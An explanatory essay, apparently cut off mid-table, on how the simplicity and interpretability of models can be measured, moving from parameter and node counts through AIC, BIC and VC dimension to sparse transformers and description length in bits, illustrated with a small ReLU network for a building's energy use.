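# What simplicity means for an interpretable model: short equations, large networks and trust

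## What is being claimed when a model is called simple

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, such as a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk of stroke. Someone chooses the general form of the rule, and a computer then adjusts the numbers left unset, called parameters, until the outputs come close to a set of recorded examples. Interpretability is how well people can understand the model. A common view, which is partly right, is that a short equation is interpretable because it is simple and a large neural network is opaque because it is complex. But this view treats several properties as one, when a model can have each of them separately.

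### A network written as an equation

Take a building's daily energy use, with two inputs: the thermostat setting x₁ and the outdoor temperature x₂. A formula is a model written as a mathematical expression in named variables, constants and familiar operations. About the plainest formula for the building is

y = p + qx₁ + rx₂

which has three parameters, p, q and r.

A neural network starts from the same ingredients. It computes several weighted sums of the inputs, replaces each sum by zero wherever it is negative, and combines the results in one more weighted sum. The intermediate results go by the name of hidden units. With three of them, the building's network is

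h₁ = max(0, b₁ + w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂)

h₂ = max(0, b₂ + w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂)

h₃ = max(0, b₃ + w₃₁x₁ + w₃₂x₂)

y = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃

The operation max(0, z), called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, the four lines would reduce to the three-parameter formula above.

Each of the three hidden units has two weights (the w's) and a bias (b), which is an added constant, making nine parameters. The last line has three more weights and a bias, so the total is 13. The layout comes from Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, and lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) reproduce it. The online notes *Shallow Neural Networks* give ten parameters for the same network with a single input, and a second input adds one weight to each hidden unit.

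Putting the first three lines into the fourth gives a single expression:

y = c + v₁max(0, b₁ + w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂) + v₂max(0, b₂ + w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂) + v₃max(0, b₃ + w₃₁x₁ + w₃₂x₂)

A neural network is also an equation, but a long one. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) makes the same point in passing, and adds that networks are a very different kind of equation from those in physics textbooks. A standard network might take a page to write out where a formula takes a line, and many networks have millions of parameters.

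How easy the network is to understand also depends on the values of its 13 parameters. Suppose they come out so that h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = 4 + 2h₁ + 3h₂, with everything else zero. One sentence then describes the whole network: energy use is four units a day, plus two for every degree of heating and three for every degree of cooling. The general equation covers an enormous family of curves, but this one is easy to grasp. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) lists among the unsettled questions about simplicity whether it belongs to a class of models or to one model with its parameters already fixed. People who call a model simple rarely specify which they mean.

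### Two reasons for wanting simplicity

People prefer simple models for two reasons. The older is Occam's razor, the principle that, other things being equal, the simpler theory is better. Applied to models, it implies that the simpler of two candidates is more likely to be true or to predict new data well. The other reason is that people can understand a simple model. The two reasons often appear together, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for the other.

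Philosophers distinguish two versions of the razor: that it is rational to believe the simpler theory, and that it is rational to work with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* explains, the two need different defences. Defending the first requires showing why simpler theories should be true more often, while defending the second requires only a practical advantage. It is also not obvious what to count when measuring simplicity. When astronomers postulated Neptune, which they could not yet observe directly, they added an object to the solar system but kept the theory shorter by leaving the laws of motion unchanged.

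Ockham's razor has a mixed record as a guide to prediction. A simple model is a restricted one, and Dubova and colleagues conclude that restrictions help when the assumptions behind them are right and hurt when they are wrong. They find little evidence that complex models predict reoffending, or the later lives of children in fragile families, better than models with a few important variables. But they also describe double descent, in which prediction error first rises as a model gains parameters and then falls again. In their example, the data come from a third-degree polynomial (a curve with terms up to x³), and fits of degree three and degree one thousand both predict well. How well such oversized models predict in entirely new settings remains an open question.

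The statistician Leo Breiman held that machine learning models must be complex to be accurate, a claim that *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) revisits after 25 years. If Breiman was right, simple models predict less accurately, and only the understanding they provide can justify using them. Breiman also observed that many different models often fit the same data equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. A good fit therefore does not identify the process that generated the data, whether the formula is short or long.

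Even if Occam's razor held without exception and the simpler model always predicted better, a hospital would only have a reason to rely on that model's predictions, as it would after a good score on a test set. It would not yet have a reason to think that a doctor could follow how the model reaches them. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. But people who ask for an interpretable model want something that accuracy does not provide.

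Dubova and colleagues conclude that having few components is "not a reliable proxy" for how well people understand a model's workings. Their examples include a nonlinear model with a single parameter that can trace almost any pattern, including the outline of an elephant, and a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons that scientists find informative once they think in terms of brain areas.

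Understanding a model does not make it true. A regression of the price of LEGO sets on the age printed on the box is easy to understand, but the estimated effect of age can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the regression also includes the number and weight of the pieces.

### What it would mean to understand a model

Lipton challenged the claim that linear models (weighted sums, like the building's three-parameter formula) are interpretable and deep networks are not. He found that researchers constantly made this claim but seldom defined "interpretable", so he distinguished some of the things they might have meant. Two of these meanings are directly relevant to formulas and networks.

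Simulatability is whether a person, given the model and an input, can work out the output in reasonable time. The building's network meets this standard. With the thermostat at 20 and the outdoor temperature at 5, h₁ is 15, h₂ is 0, and y is 4 + 30 = 34. Even with awkward decimals for all 13 parameters, the calculation takes a few minutes with a pencil. Lipton grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that a very large model of any type would fail under any reading of the word. He therefore concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the input) can be harder to follow than a compact network. He also notes that a large model can take little work to simulate for a single input. A decision tree may have a huge number of branches,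 but each input passes through only a handful, so a reader may be able to trace one decision without being able to take in the whole tree.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and step of the calculation has its own meaning. With the convenient numbers above, the building's network is decomposable because h₁ is degrees of heating, h₂ is degrees of cooling, and the 2 and the 3 are energy per degree. Training does not tend to produce such numbers. Multiplying w₁₁ and w₁₂ by ten and dividing v₁ by ten leaves every output unchanged, but v₁ is now 0.2 and is no longer the energy per degree of heating. An individual weight in a network often has meaning only in combination with others.

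Short formulas can also be misread. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative coefficient, depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A reader who takes the coefficient as the vaccine's effect will be wrong. And a linear model is not decomposable if its inputs are obscure, heavily processed quantities.

(Lipton has a further notion, algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. Linear models win there without much dispute, since one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. That is worth knowing, but it does little to help anyone read the solution.)

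*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these categories. It describes symbolic regression, a search over expressions for a formula that fits data, as a method that "targets simulatability" by looking for economical expressions. Researchers can test with people whether a given short expression achieves this aim. Neither simulatability nor decomposability has a standard test. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by asking respondents to pick a formula's output from several choices, and decomposability by asking them to judge how the formula behaves while one variable moves through an interval.

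Rowan and Doostan approached the problem from the physical sciences, where researchers use symbolic regression and the related technique of equation discovery to look for laws of nature in data. They read that literature to see what researchers mean by "interpretable" and found three notions.

A model is sparse when it has few terms or few nonzero parameters. As Rowan and Doostan word it, the expression must also use familiar functions. The building's network is moderately sparse, since six of its 13 parameters are zero.

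Transparency is how easily a reader can infer a model's behaviour over a wide range of inputs by looking at it. Lipton uses the word more broadly, to cover all his notions about how a model works, but the narrower sense is more useful to a judge because it describes something a particular reader either can or cannot do. Transparency requires more than simulatability. If the 13 parameters of the building's network are arbitrary decimals, its three hidden units will switch on and off along three lines in the plane of the two temperatures. These lines can divide the plane into as many as seven regions, each with a different linear formula. A patient reader can calculate the output at any point, but would need to do much more work to see where energy use rises and falls.

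A mechanism is the process or principle that produces a behaviour, as opposed to a description of that behaviour. In the building, the mechanism is the flow of heat through the walls, which is faster when the temperature difference is larger. The equation with the numbers 2 and 3 does not contain that fact, so a reader who sees it there is supplying it from their knowledge of physics.

Rowan and Doostan then tabulated 16 works on equation discovery and symbolic regression by the notions of interpretability each relies on. All 16 treat interpretability as sparsity. Eight also treat it as transparency, and two also as mechanism. Seven rely only on sparsity, and one combines all three notions.

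Rowan and Doostan chose the 16 works for discussion and did not sample them systematically. Most of the works never define the term, so Rowan and Doostan often had to infer its meaning from context. In one case they note a hint of mechanism in their discussion but do not record it in their table. Still, a miscount of one or two would not change the main finding, and some of the wording is hard to read any other way. For example, one of the 16 describes its models as "sparse and hence interpretable". Another, a review of symbolic regression, counts models as interpretable "if expressed as mathematical equations". Taken literally, that includes every neural network. The review also requires that a reader be able to trace the relationship between input and output succinctly, and only that condition could exclude a neural network.

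Sparsity may appeal partly because a computer can check it. A search program can count terms millions of times an hour, whereas judging transparency takes a reader, and judging mechanism takes a reader who knows the field. Rowan and Doostan favor mechanism. They call a model in the physical sciences interpretable when it follows from basic physical principles, or when it is an empirical component of a model that does. They use examples such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion to argue that a sparse equation can fail this test.

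### What a judge of the claim has to ask

Lipton wrote, "Any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition," and the same applies to calling a model simple. A simple model could be one that has few parameters, takes few bits to describe, needs little computation, or takes a person little effort to read. These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so a claim that a model is simple is too vague to be false unless it specifies the measure.

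Whether a model is simple also depends on the reader. A heating engineer sees at once what h₁ and h₂ are, but a tenant given the same equation may not. Dubova and colleagues give prior knowledge of the domain as one of the main reasons why counting a model's components fails to predict understanding. No count taken from the model alone can include that knowledge.

Whether a reader understands a model well enough also depends on what the model is used for. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so the model correctly described patients under existing care. But if hospitals had used it to decide whom to treat first, it would have given asthmatic patients low priority and removed the treatment that kept them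 alive. A reader could have understood the model well enough to use it for describing outcomes but not for setting treatment priorities.

The last question is whether the simple model is the deployed system or an approximation of it. A bank might score its customers with a million-parameter network and show the regulator a surrogate, a ten-term formula fitted to imitate the network's outputs. The answers about measure, reader and use would then apply to the formula, not to the network making the decisions.

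## Counting parameters, terms and operations

Counting is the most common way to measure a model's simplicity, but what is customarily counted depends on the type of model. A bank that compares a ten-term formula with a million-parameter network, for example, has counted terms in one and parameters in the other. Comparing different types of model only makes sense if the same thing is counted in each.

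### How to count

The usual way to measure the size of a formula is to draw it as an expression tree and count the nodes. Each operation is a node with its inputs below it, and each variable or constant is a node at the end of a branch.

The online statistics chapter *Lesson 7 Fitting equations* compares two rules for estimating a person's maximum heart rate. The first is 220 − Age, where 220 is the value that gives the smallest average error against heart rates measured on a treadmill. Its expression tree has three nodes: a minus sign at the top, with 220 and Age below it. The second rule, 208 − 0.7 × Age, fits the data better. Its tree has five nodes: the minus sign, 208, the multiplication sign, 0.7 and Age. Both rules give 180 at age 40, but at 70 the first gives 150 and the second 159.

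The first rule has one parameter and the second has two. The first also has a slope, but it is fixed at 1 before fitting, and a parameter count includes only the numbers that fitting can change.

The same method works for the building's energy use.

| Model | Nodes | Operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 − Age | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 208 − 0.7 × Age | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Building, plain formula | 9 | 4 | 3 |
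| Building, network with convenient numbers | 17 | 8 | 13, of which 7 are not zero |
| Building, network with arbitrary numbers | 43 | 21 | 13 |

The last two rows have the same number of parameters, but one tree is less than half the size of the other because writing out the convenient network eliminates the zeros and ones.

Tree size also depends on how someone writes the formula. (x + 1)² has five nodes and x² + 2x + 1 has nine, though they are the same function. PySR, the symbolic regression program that *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* used in its benchmark, counts each node as one by default, but lets the user give any operation, variable or constant a different weight. If constants count double, the heart-rate rules go from 3 and 5 to 4 and 7. A user who finds sines hard to read can give them a higher weight. Because these weights are the user's judgement, a complexity of 12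 in one study may not match a complexity of 12 in another. A reader needs both the complexity and the number of parameters, which *SymbolFit* (2024), a paper that applies symbolic regression to curve fitting, lists in separate columns.

For a linear model, people usually count the nonzero coefficients, and for a decision tree, the questions or end points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses these counts as stand-ins for interpretability within each type of model, but does not rank different types, on the grounds that no consistent and objective comparison exists. For a network, people count weights and biases. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a thousand biases.

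### The case for few parameters

Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), tied simplicity to how easily evidence could refute a theory. A straight line can pass through any two points, so it takes a third to refute the claim that the data lie on a line. A parabola has one more parameter and can pass through three, so it takes a fourth. Popper thought scientists should prefer the theory with fewer parameters because it is easier to refute.

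The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys went further, holding that laws with fewer adjustable parameters are also more probable before any data come in. Popper objected that every straight line is also a parabola whose x² coefficient is zero, so the claim that a curve is a straight line cannot be more probable than the claim that it is a parabola. The standard reply is to compare the claim that the coefficient is zero with the claim that it is not. These claims exclude each other, so the first can logically be more probable. Popper and Jeffreys disagreed about why simplicity matters, but both measured it by counting parameters.

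Statisticians turned the idea into penalties. The two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower score is better. An extra parameter can only improve the fit, which lowers the last term, but it raises the first term by 2 under AIC and by ln n under BIC, or about 4.6 for the 100 people in the heart-rate data. If the errors follow a bell curve, the second parameter lowers the AIC when it cuts the sum of squared errors by more than about 2%, and lowers the BIC when it cuts the sum by more than about 4.5%.

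AIC's penalty corrects for a model's tendency to fit the data it was fitted to better than new data. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of the models. Both derivations assume plenty of data and a model whose fit changes smoothly with each parameter. Linear models and low-degree polynomials usually meet these conditions, and their parameter count is a reasonable guide to how flexibly they can fit the data.

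### One parameter that fits any data

The one-parameter model that can draw an elephant breaks those conditions. Steven Piantadosi published a version in 2018 under the title *One parameter is always enough*, and Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains the construction step by step. The function is

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α)

where x = 0, 1, 2 and so on numbers the data points, τ sets the precision, and α is the only fitted parameter. By changing α alone, Boué produces animal outlines, a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and small colour pictures made of 3,072 numbers each.

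The digits of α store the data. For example, the data points 0.75, 0.25 and 0.625 are 110, 010 and 101 when written in binary with three bits each. Joined together behind a binary point, these bits give α = 0.110010101, or 0.791015625 in decimal, which is already close to the first data point. Multiplying α by 2³ = 8 moves the binary point three places to the right and gives 6.328125. Dropping the 6 leaves 0.328125, which begins with the bits 010 and so is close to the second data point. Multiplying by 8 again and dropping the whole number gives 0.625, the third data point. Each value has an error of less than 1/8, and using more bits per point can make the error as small as desired.

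Dropping the whole number makes the function jump, which would look suspicious. Boué hides the jump with a sine, which repeats, so adding whole turns doesn't change its value. He first transforms each data point in a way that the sine will undo, then stores the transformed values as before. This gives the smooth formula above, but the maximum error is about six times larger.

To encode 100 data points at 10 bits each, the single parameter needs about 1,000 bits, or 300 decimal digits. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant bits, enough for five of the points. *spfit*, a program that implements Boué's method, fits a series of carbon dioxide measurements with one parameter and prints its first 30 or so digits, with a note that there are 1,661 more.

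AIC fails here because the penalty for one parameter is only 2, while the fit can be as close as anyone wants. This function would therefore score better than any reasonable model of the data. Counting nodes fails too. The formula has 12 nodes, fewer than the building's network with convenient numbers, even though one sentence can describe that network. A closer fit requires a longer α, but neither count includes its length, which is one reason to measure in bits instead.

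The function also does not predict anything. Boué stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in about 230 digits, then used the formula to generate values for later days. These jumped at random within the range of the earlier prices, because no stored digits were left.

This function does not show that counting parameters is useless in practice, because nobody would propose it as a serious model. Within one family, such as polynomials of rising degree, more parameters do mean more freedom. But the number of parameters means something different in each family, so the counts alone don't show that a formula with five parameters is simpler than a network with fifty.

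### A sine wave that can match any labels

Suppose each model in a family labels points as positive or negative. The family's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. In a plane, straight boundaries can separate three points in every possible way, as long as the points are not in a line, but they cannot do this for any four. With d inputs, the VC dimension of straight boundaries is d + 1, which is also the number of parameters in the boundary's equation (d weights and one bias).

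A model family's parameter count does not always match its VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against confusing the two. Its counterexample is the family that labels x by the sign of sin(ax), which has one parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension.

The reason is again that a can encode a list. If the points are at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a is 2π times a binary fraction, then doubling x shifts the fraction by one bit, just as multiplying by 8 shifted α by three. The sine is positive when the leading bit after the shift is 0, because the wave is in the first half of its cycle, and negative when that bit is 1. The labels plus, minus, minus, plus therefore become the bits 0110, with a final 1 added so that no point lands exactly on zero. The binary fraction 0.01101 is 0.40625 in decimal, which makes a about 2.55, and sin(a), sin(2a),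 sin(4a) and sin(8a) have the required signs. The same method works for any number of points. The web page *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* depicts the result as a slalom, with the wave passing above the points of one colour and below those of the other.

An infinite VC dimension means that, for any number of points, the family can match every possible labelling of some set of that size, but not necessarily of every set. For example, no value of a gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels plus, plus, minus, plus. VC dimension also describes the whole family, and a single member such as sin(2.55x) is easy to understand.

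### Networks with more parameters than data

A one-parameter function can be far more flexible than its parameter count suggests, whereas the count tends to overstate the flexibility of large networks. Many large networks have more parameters than training examples, so by the reasoning behind the Akaike information criterion (AIC) they should memorise the examples and predict badly.

Large networks can memorise their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of standard image collections, and image networks still learned nearly all of the meaningless labels. But the same kinds of network labelled new images well when trained on the correct labels.

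Part of the explanation is that when many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the model ends up with. Suppose the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example, in which x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and y = 5. The weights 1 and 2 fit it exactly, but so do −95 and 50. Standard training starts near zero and takes small steps in whichever direction reduces the error fastest. If it starts at exactly zero, it ends at 1 and 2, the smallest weights that fit. If x₁ then changes from 1 to 1.1, the small weights predict 5.1, which is sensible, while the large ones predict −4.5. For linear models, it can be proved that training leads to the smallest weights in this way. Researchers see a similar tendency toward smooth solutions in deep networks, but they do not have a complete theory of it.

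Parameters can also be redundant. In the building's network, rescaling a hidden unit's v can cancel a rescaling of its weights and bias. Each of the three hidden units therefore has one redundant parameter, so the network's 13 parameters let it vary in at most ten independent ways.

Statisticians estimate an effective number of parameters, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to its training data. In ordinary linear regression, one can raise a single recorded outcome by one unit, refit the model, and see how far the prediction for that case moves. Doing this separately for each case and adding up the movements gives the number of coefficients. A penalty on large coefficients makes this sum smaller, even though the model has as many coefficients as before.

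Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, extended this measure to predictions on new inputs. For linear regression, decision trees and boosting (which adds many small models together), they found that the double descent curve turned back into the traditional U shape when they plotted error against the effective number of parameters. For deep networks, Nakkiran and colleagues proposed effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. It depends on the method and length of training as well as the size of the network.

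These measures help explain why large networks predict well, but they do not make a network easier to read, because a million-parameter network that behaves as though it had a few hundred parameters still contains a million numbers.

### Whether sparse networks are readable

Counting only the nonzero parameters better reflects how much a reader has to trace, since connections with a weight of zero can be ignored. The remaining connections may also be easier to understand. In an ordinary, dense network, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. This is harder to do when each unit has only a few connections.

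But removing connections does not make the remaining ones meaningful. In Lipton's flu example, the vaccination coefficient would be just as misleading in a model with three terms. Some dense structures are also easy to read. If a unit takes an image as input, a person can view its thousand weights as a picture, and removing most of them may leave only scattered dots.

The best evidence for sparsity comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each task. The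 sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (units and the channels between them) and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output.

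Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting how a model handles unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence of understanding it than finding a small circuit is.

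This success covers only a small part of each network. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability" and accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

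One of their findings is evidence against judging a model's readability by its total number of parameters. When they made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted better and its circuits became smaller. The extra parameters were all zeros, but they gave training more choice about where to put the connections and left fewer connections on each unit.

These sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce readable versions of the most capable models. For tabular data, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods take significantly longer to train when they explicitly search for sparse models.

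Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the nonzero weights a person could understand individually, without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied preserved at least 75% of its effect, and keeping it everywhere else preserved at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that applied everywhere would be useless.

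In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% of the nonzero weights tested had rules that held up reliably on ten fresh samples of text. The figure was 9.6% for a second sparse model, 1.5% for that model's dense counterpart, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. On the text used to write the rules, Pythia-70m's figure was 12%.

Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable short rule. The share of weights explained also depends on whether zeros are included. About 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard a zero as trivially interpretable because it does nothing. Including the zeros would raise the share from 15% to over 99% without explaining anything more about what the network does. Even a rule that passes only identifies when a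 weight matters, so a reader would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

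## Measuring description length in bits

A model's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. Unlike a parameter count, it includes every digit of every parameter, so the one-parameter function that fits any data no longer counts as simple. A model's errors can also be measured in bits, so they can be added to its description length.

### Paying for the model and its errors

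Imagine sending the maximum heart rates of 100 people to a colleague who already has their ages. One way is to send every heart rate in full. Another is to send a formula first, followed by the correction that each person's prediction needs. If the formula fits well, the corrections are small and take few bits. This is a two-part code, and its total length is

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L is length (not likelihood, as in AIC and BIC), M is the model, D is the data, and D | M is the data for someone who already has the model. In 1978 the statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the model with the smallest total, a rule called minimum description length.

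The second term comes from information theory. If a model gives an outcome the probability p, the most efficient code for that outcome uses −log₂ p bits. An outcome with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A model that gave high probabilities to what happened therefore lets the data be sent in few bits.

The first term depends on how many digits each parameter needs. With n data points, chance leaves a fitted parameter uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so finer digits are wasted. That leaves roughly √n distinguishable values. Specifying one takes ½ log₂ n bits, so k parameters take (k/2) log₂ n bits. For 100 points, that is about 3.3 bits per parameter, enough to choose among ten values.

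Describing two parameters takes 6.6 bits and describing ten takes 33.2, a difference of 26.6 bits. If the errors follow a bell curve, a better fit saves (n/2) log₂(old squared error / new squared error) bits, where n is 100. Saving 26.6 bits requires a ratio of 2^0.53, or about 1.45, so the ten-parameter model has to cut the squared error by about 31% to make up for its extra parameters. If it cuts the error by only 20%, it saves 16.1 bits, and the two-parameter model still gives the shorter total description by 10.5 bits.

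This description length is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) divided by 2 ln 2, which converts it to bits. Measuring in bits becomes more useful than BIC when the code also counts the bits needed for the form of the expression, and for all the digits of a parameter that needs unusually many.

### The shortest possible program

A two-part code still requires someone to choose a code. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure that depends on this choice as little as possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs the object. A string of a million bits that repeats 01 has a low K, because a short program can print 01 half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because there are far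 fewer short programs than long strings. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in 500 have a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

The invariance theorem limits how much the language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object s,

K_A(s) ≤ K_B(s) + c

To prove this, we write an interpreter for B in language A and attach the shortest B program for s. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every s. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a fixed amount.

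That amount is negligible for an object with billions of bits, but not for a short formula. An interpreter can take thousands of bits, while each heart-rate rule takes a few dozen at most. The theorem therefore leaves open which rule is shorter, and it doesn't establish that one short formula is simpler than another in every language.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose some program could calculate K for any string. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a K above a billion bits. The second program is only a few lines longer than the first. If it comes to less than a billion bits, it has printed a string that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction. (If the first program is itself longer than a billion bits, a higher threshold gives the same result, because writing a larger number takes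 only a few more digits.)

People can compute only an upper bound on an object's complexity. Finding a short program for the object proves that its complexity is no higher than the program's length, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Similarly, a researcher can show that a network has a short description by producing it, whereas "this network is irreducibly complex" usually means only that nobody has found a short description yet.

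### How the choice of operations changes the ranking

Codes for formulas use a much smaller language than a general-purpose programming language, with no loops, so their lengths are easy to compute. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a code in which an expression tree with k nodes and n distinct symbols takes k log₂ n bits, because there are nᵏ ways to fill k nodes with n symbols. (He uses natural logarithms, which give lengths in nats, each about 1.44 bits.) He notes that tan(x) has a shorter code if the language includes the tangent than if it has to be written as sin(x)/cos(x).

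Adding a second formula, x × x, shows that this can reverse a ranking:

| Formula | Language with tan | Language with only sin, cos, × and ÷ |
|---|---|---|
| The tangent of x | 2 nodes, 2 symbols: 2 bits | 5 nodes, 4 symbols: 10 bits |
| x × x | 3 nodes, 2 symbols: 3 bits | 3 nodes, 2 symbols: 3 bits |

The tangent is simpler than the square in the first language, but in the second it takes more than three times as many bits to describe, even though the functions are the same in both.

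What counts as a single symbol depends partly on what the reader already knows. The building's network with convenient numbers has 17 nodes when written with the max operation. A heating engineer who already has names for degrees of heating and degrees of cooling can write it as 4 + 2h₁ + 3h₂, which has nine nodes, the same as the plain three-parameter formula. A tenant would also need the definitions of h₁ and h₂, at five nodes each, for a total of 19.

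### Coding a formula

AIC and BIC give two formulas the same score if they fit equally well and have the same number of parameters, even if one is a straight line and the other is built from nested sines. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) raises this objection and replaces the parameter count with a description length. This is the total length of a code for the formula's nodes and symbols, its fitted constants, and the data given the formula. *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026), which uses the method to find formulas for how common galaxies of different brightness and mass are, includes the same terms, plus one for any whole numbers left over from simplifying. A constant needs a longer code when the data determine it more tightly, so a finely tuned constant adds more to the description length than a rough one. As *Priors for symbolic regression*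 (2023) observes, the method penalizes formulas with many nodes, many different operations, or constants that are numerous or finely tuned.

If every fitted constant counts as the same symbol, the heart-rate rule 220 − Age has three nodes and three symbols, which take 4.8 bits, and 208 − 0.7 × Age has five nodes and four symbols, which take 10. Adding roughly 3.3 bits per parameter brings the totals to 8.1 and 16.6 bits. For 100 people, the second rule must cut the squared error by about 11% to be preferred, compared with 4.5% under BIC, because its description length also includes the multiplication sign and the extra constant.

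Most symbolic regression programs return a list of formulas, each the most accurate for its number of nodes, and leave users to decide how much extra accuracy justifies one more node. Desmond objects that there is no principled way to decide this while accuracy and complexity are in different units. Measuring both in bits gives a single best formula. But the choice still depends on the conventions of the encoding, and *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* acknowledges that its encoding treats all operations equally, although a more efficient encoding would favor simple or common operations.

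A short formula is also only as good as the search that found it. Most programs search by mutating and recombining formulas at random, and may miss the best one. The exhaustive method generates every formula up to a limit, typically ten nodes, which takes about 200 hours of processor time. The cost grows exponentially, so a much faster computer would add about one node. Desmond describes a test on 100,000 noise-free points from an unknown curve. With seven nodes, the exhaustive search found

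y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²)

The two constants are very close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, so this is the standard normal distribution, or bell curve. Of five other leading programs, only one found the curve, and it used an unnecessarily long form with 11 nodes. The others, including PySR, returned approximations.

The result also shows that a shorter formula can be harder to recognise. Statistics textbooks write the same curve as e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), which has 12 nodes. A statistician would recognise that version immediately, but would probably need a calculator to identify the seven-node one.

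### Coding a network

Storing a network's weights directly makes it look very complex. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) considered a sender and a receiver who have the same 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR10, a standard collection with ten categories, but only the sender has the labels. Without a model, sending each label takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and sending the whole set takes 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million weights, each stored as an ordinary 32-bit number, takes 32 million bits before any labels are sent, so by this measure the network is useless as a summary of the labels.

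But 32 bits per weight is only one possible code. Blier and Ollivier compared several, partly using results from earlier work:

| Method of sending the CIFAR10 labels | Length in thousands of bits | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 166 | 10% |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Weights after removing and rounding many of them | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Training restricted to a few random directions | over 92.8 | 70% |
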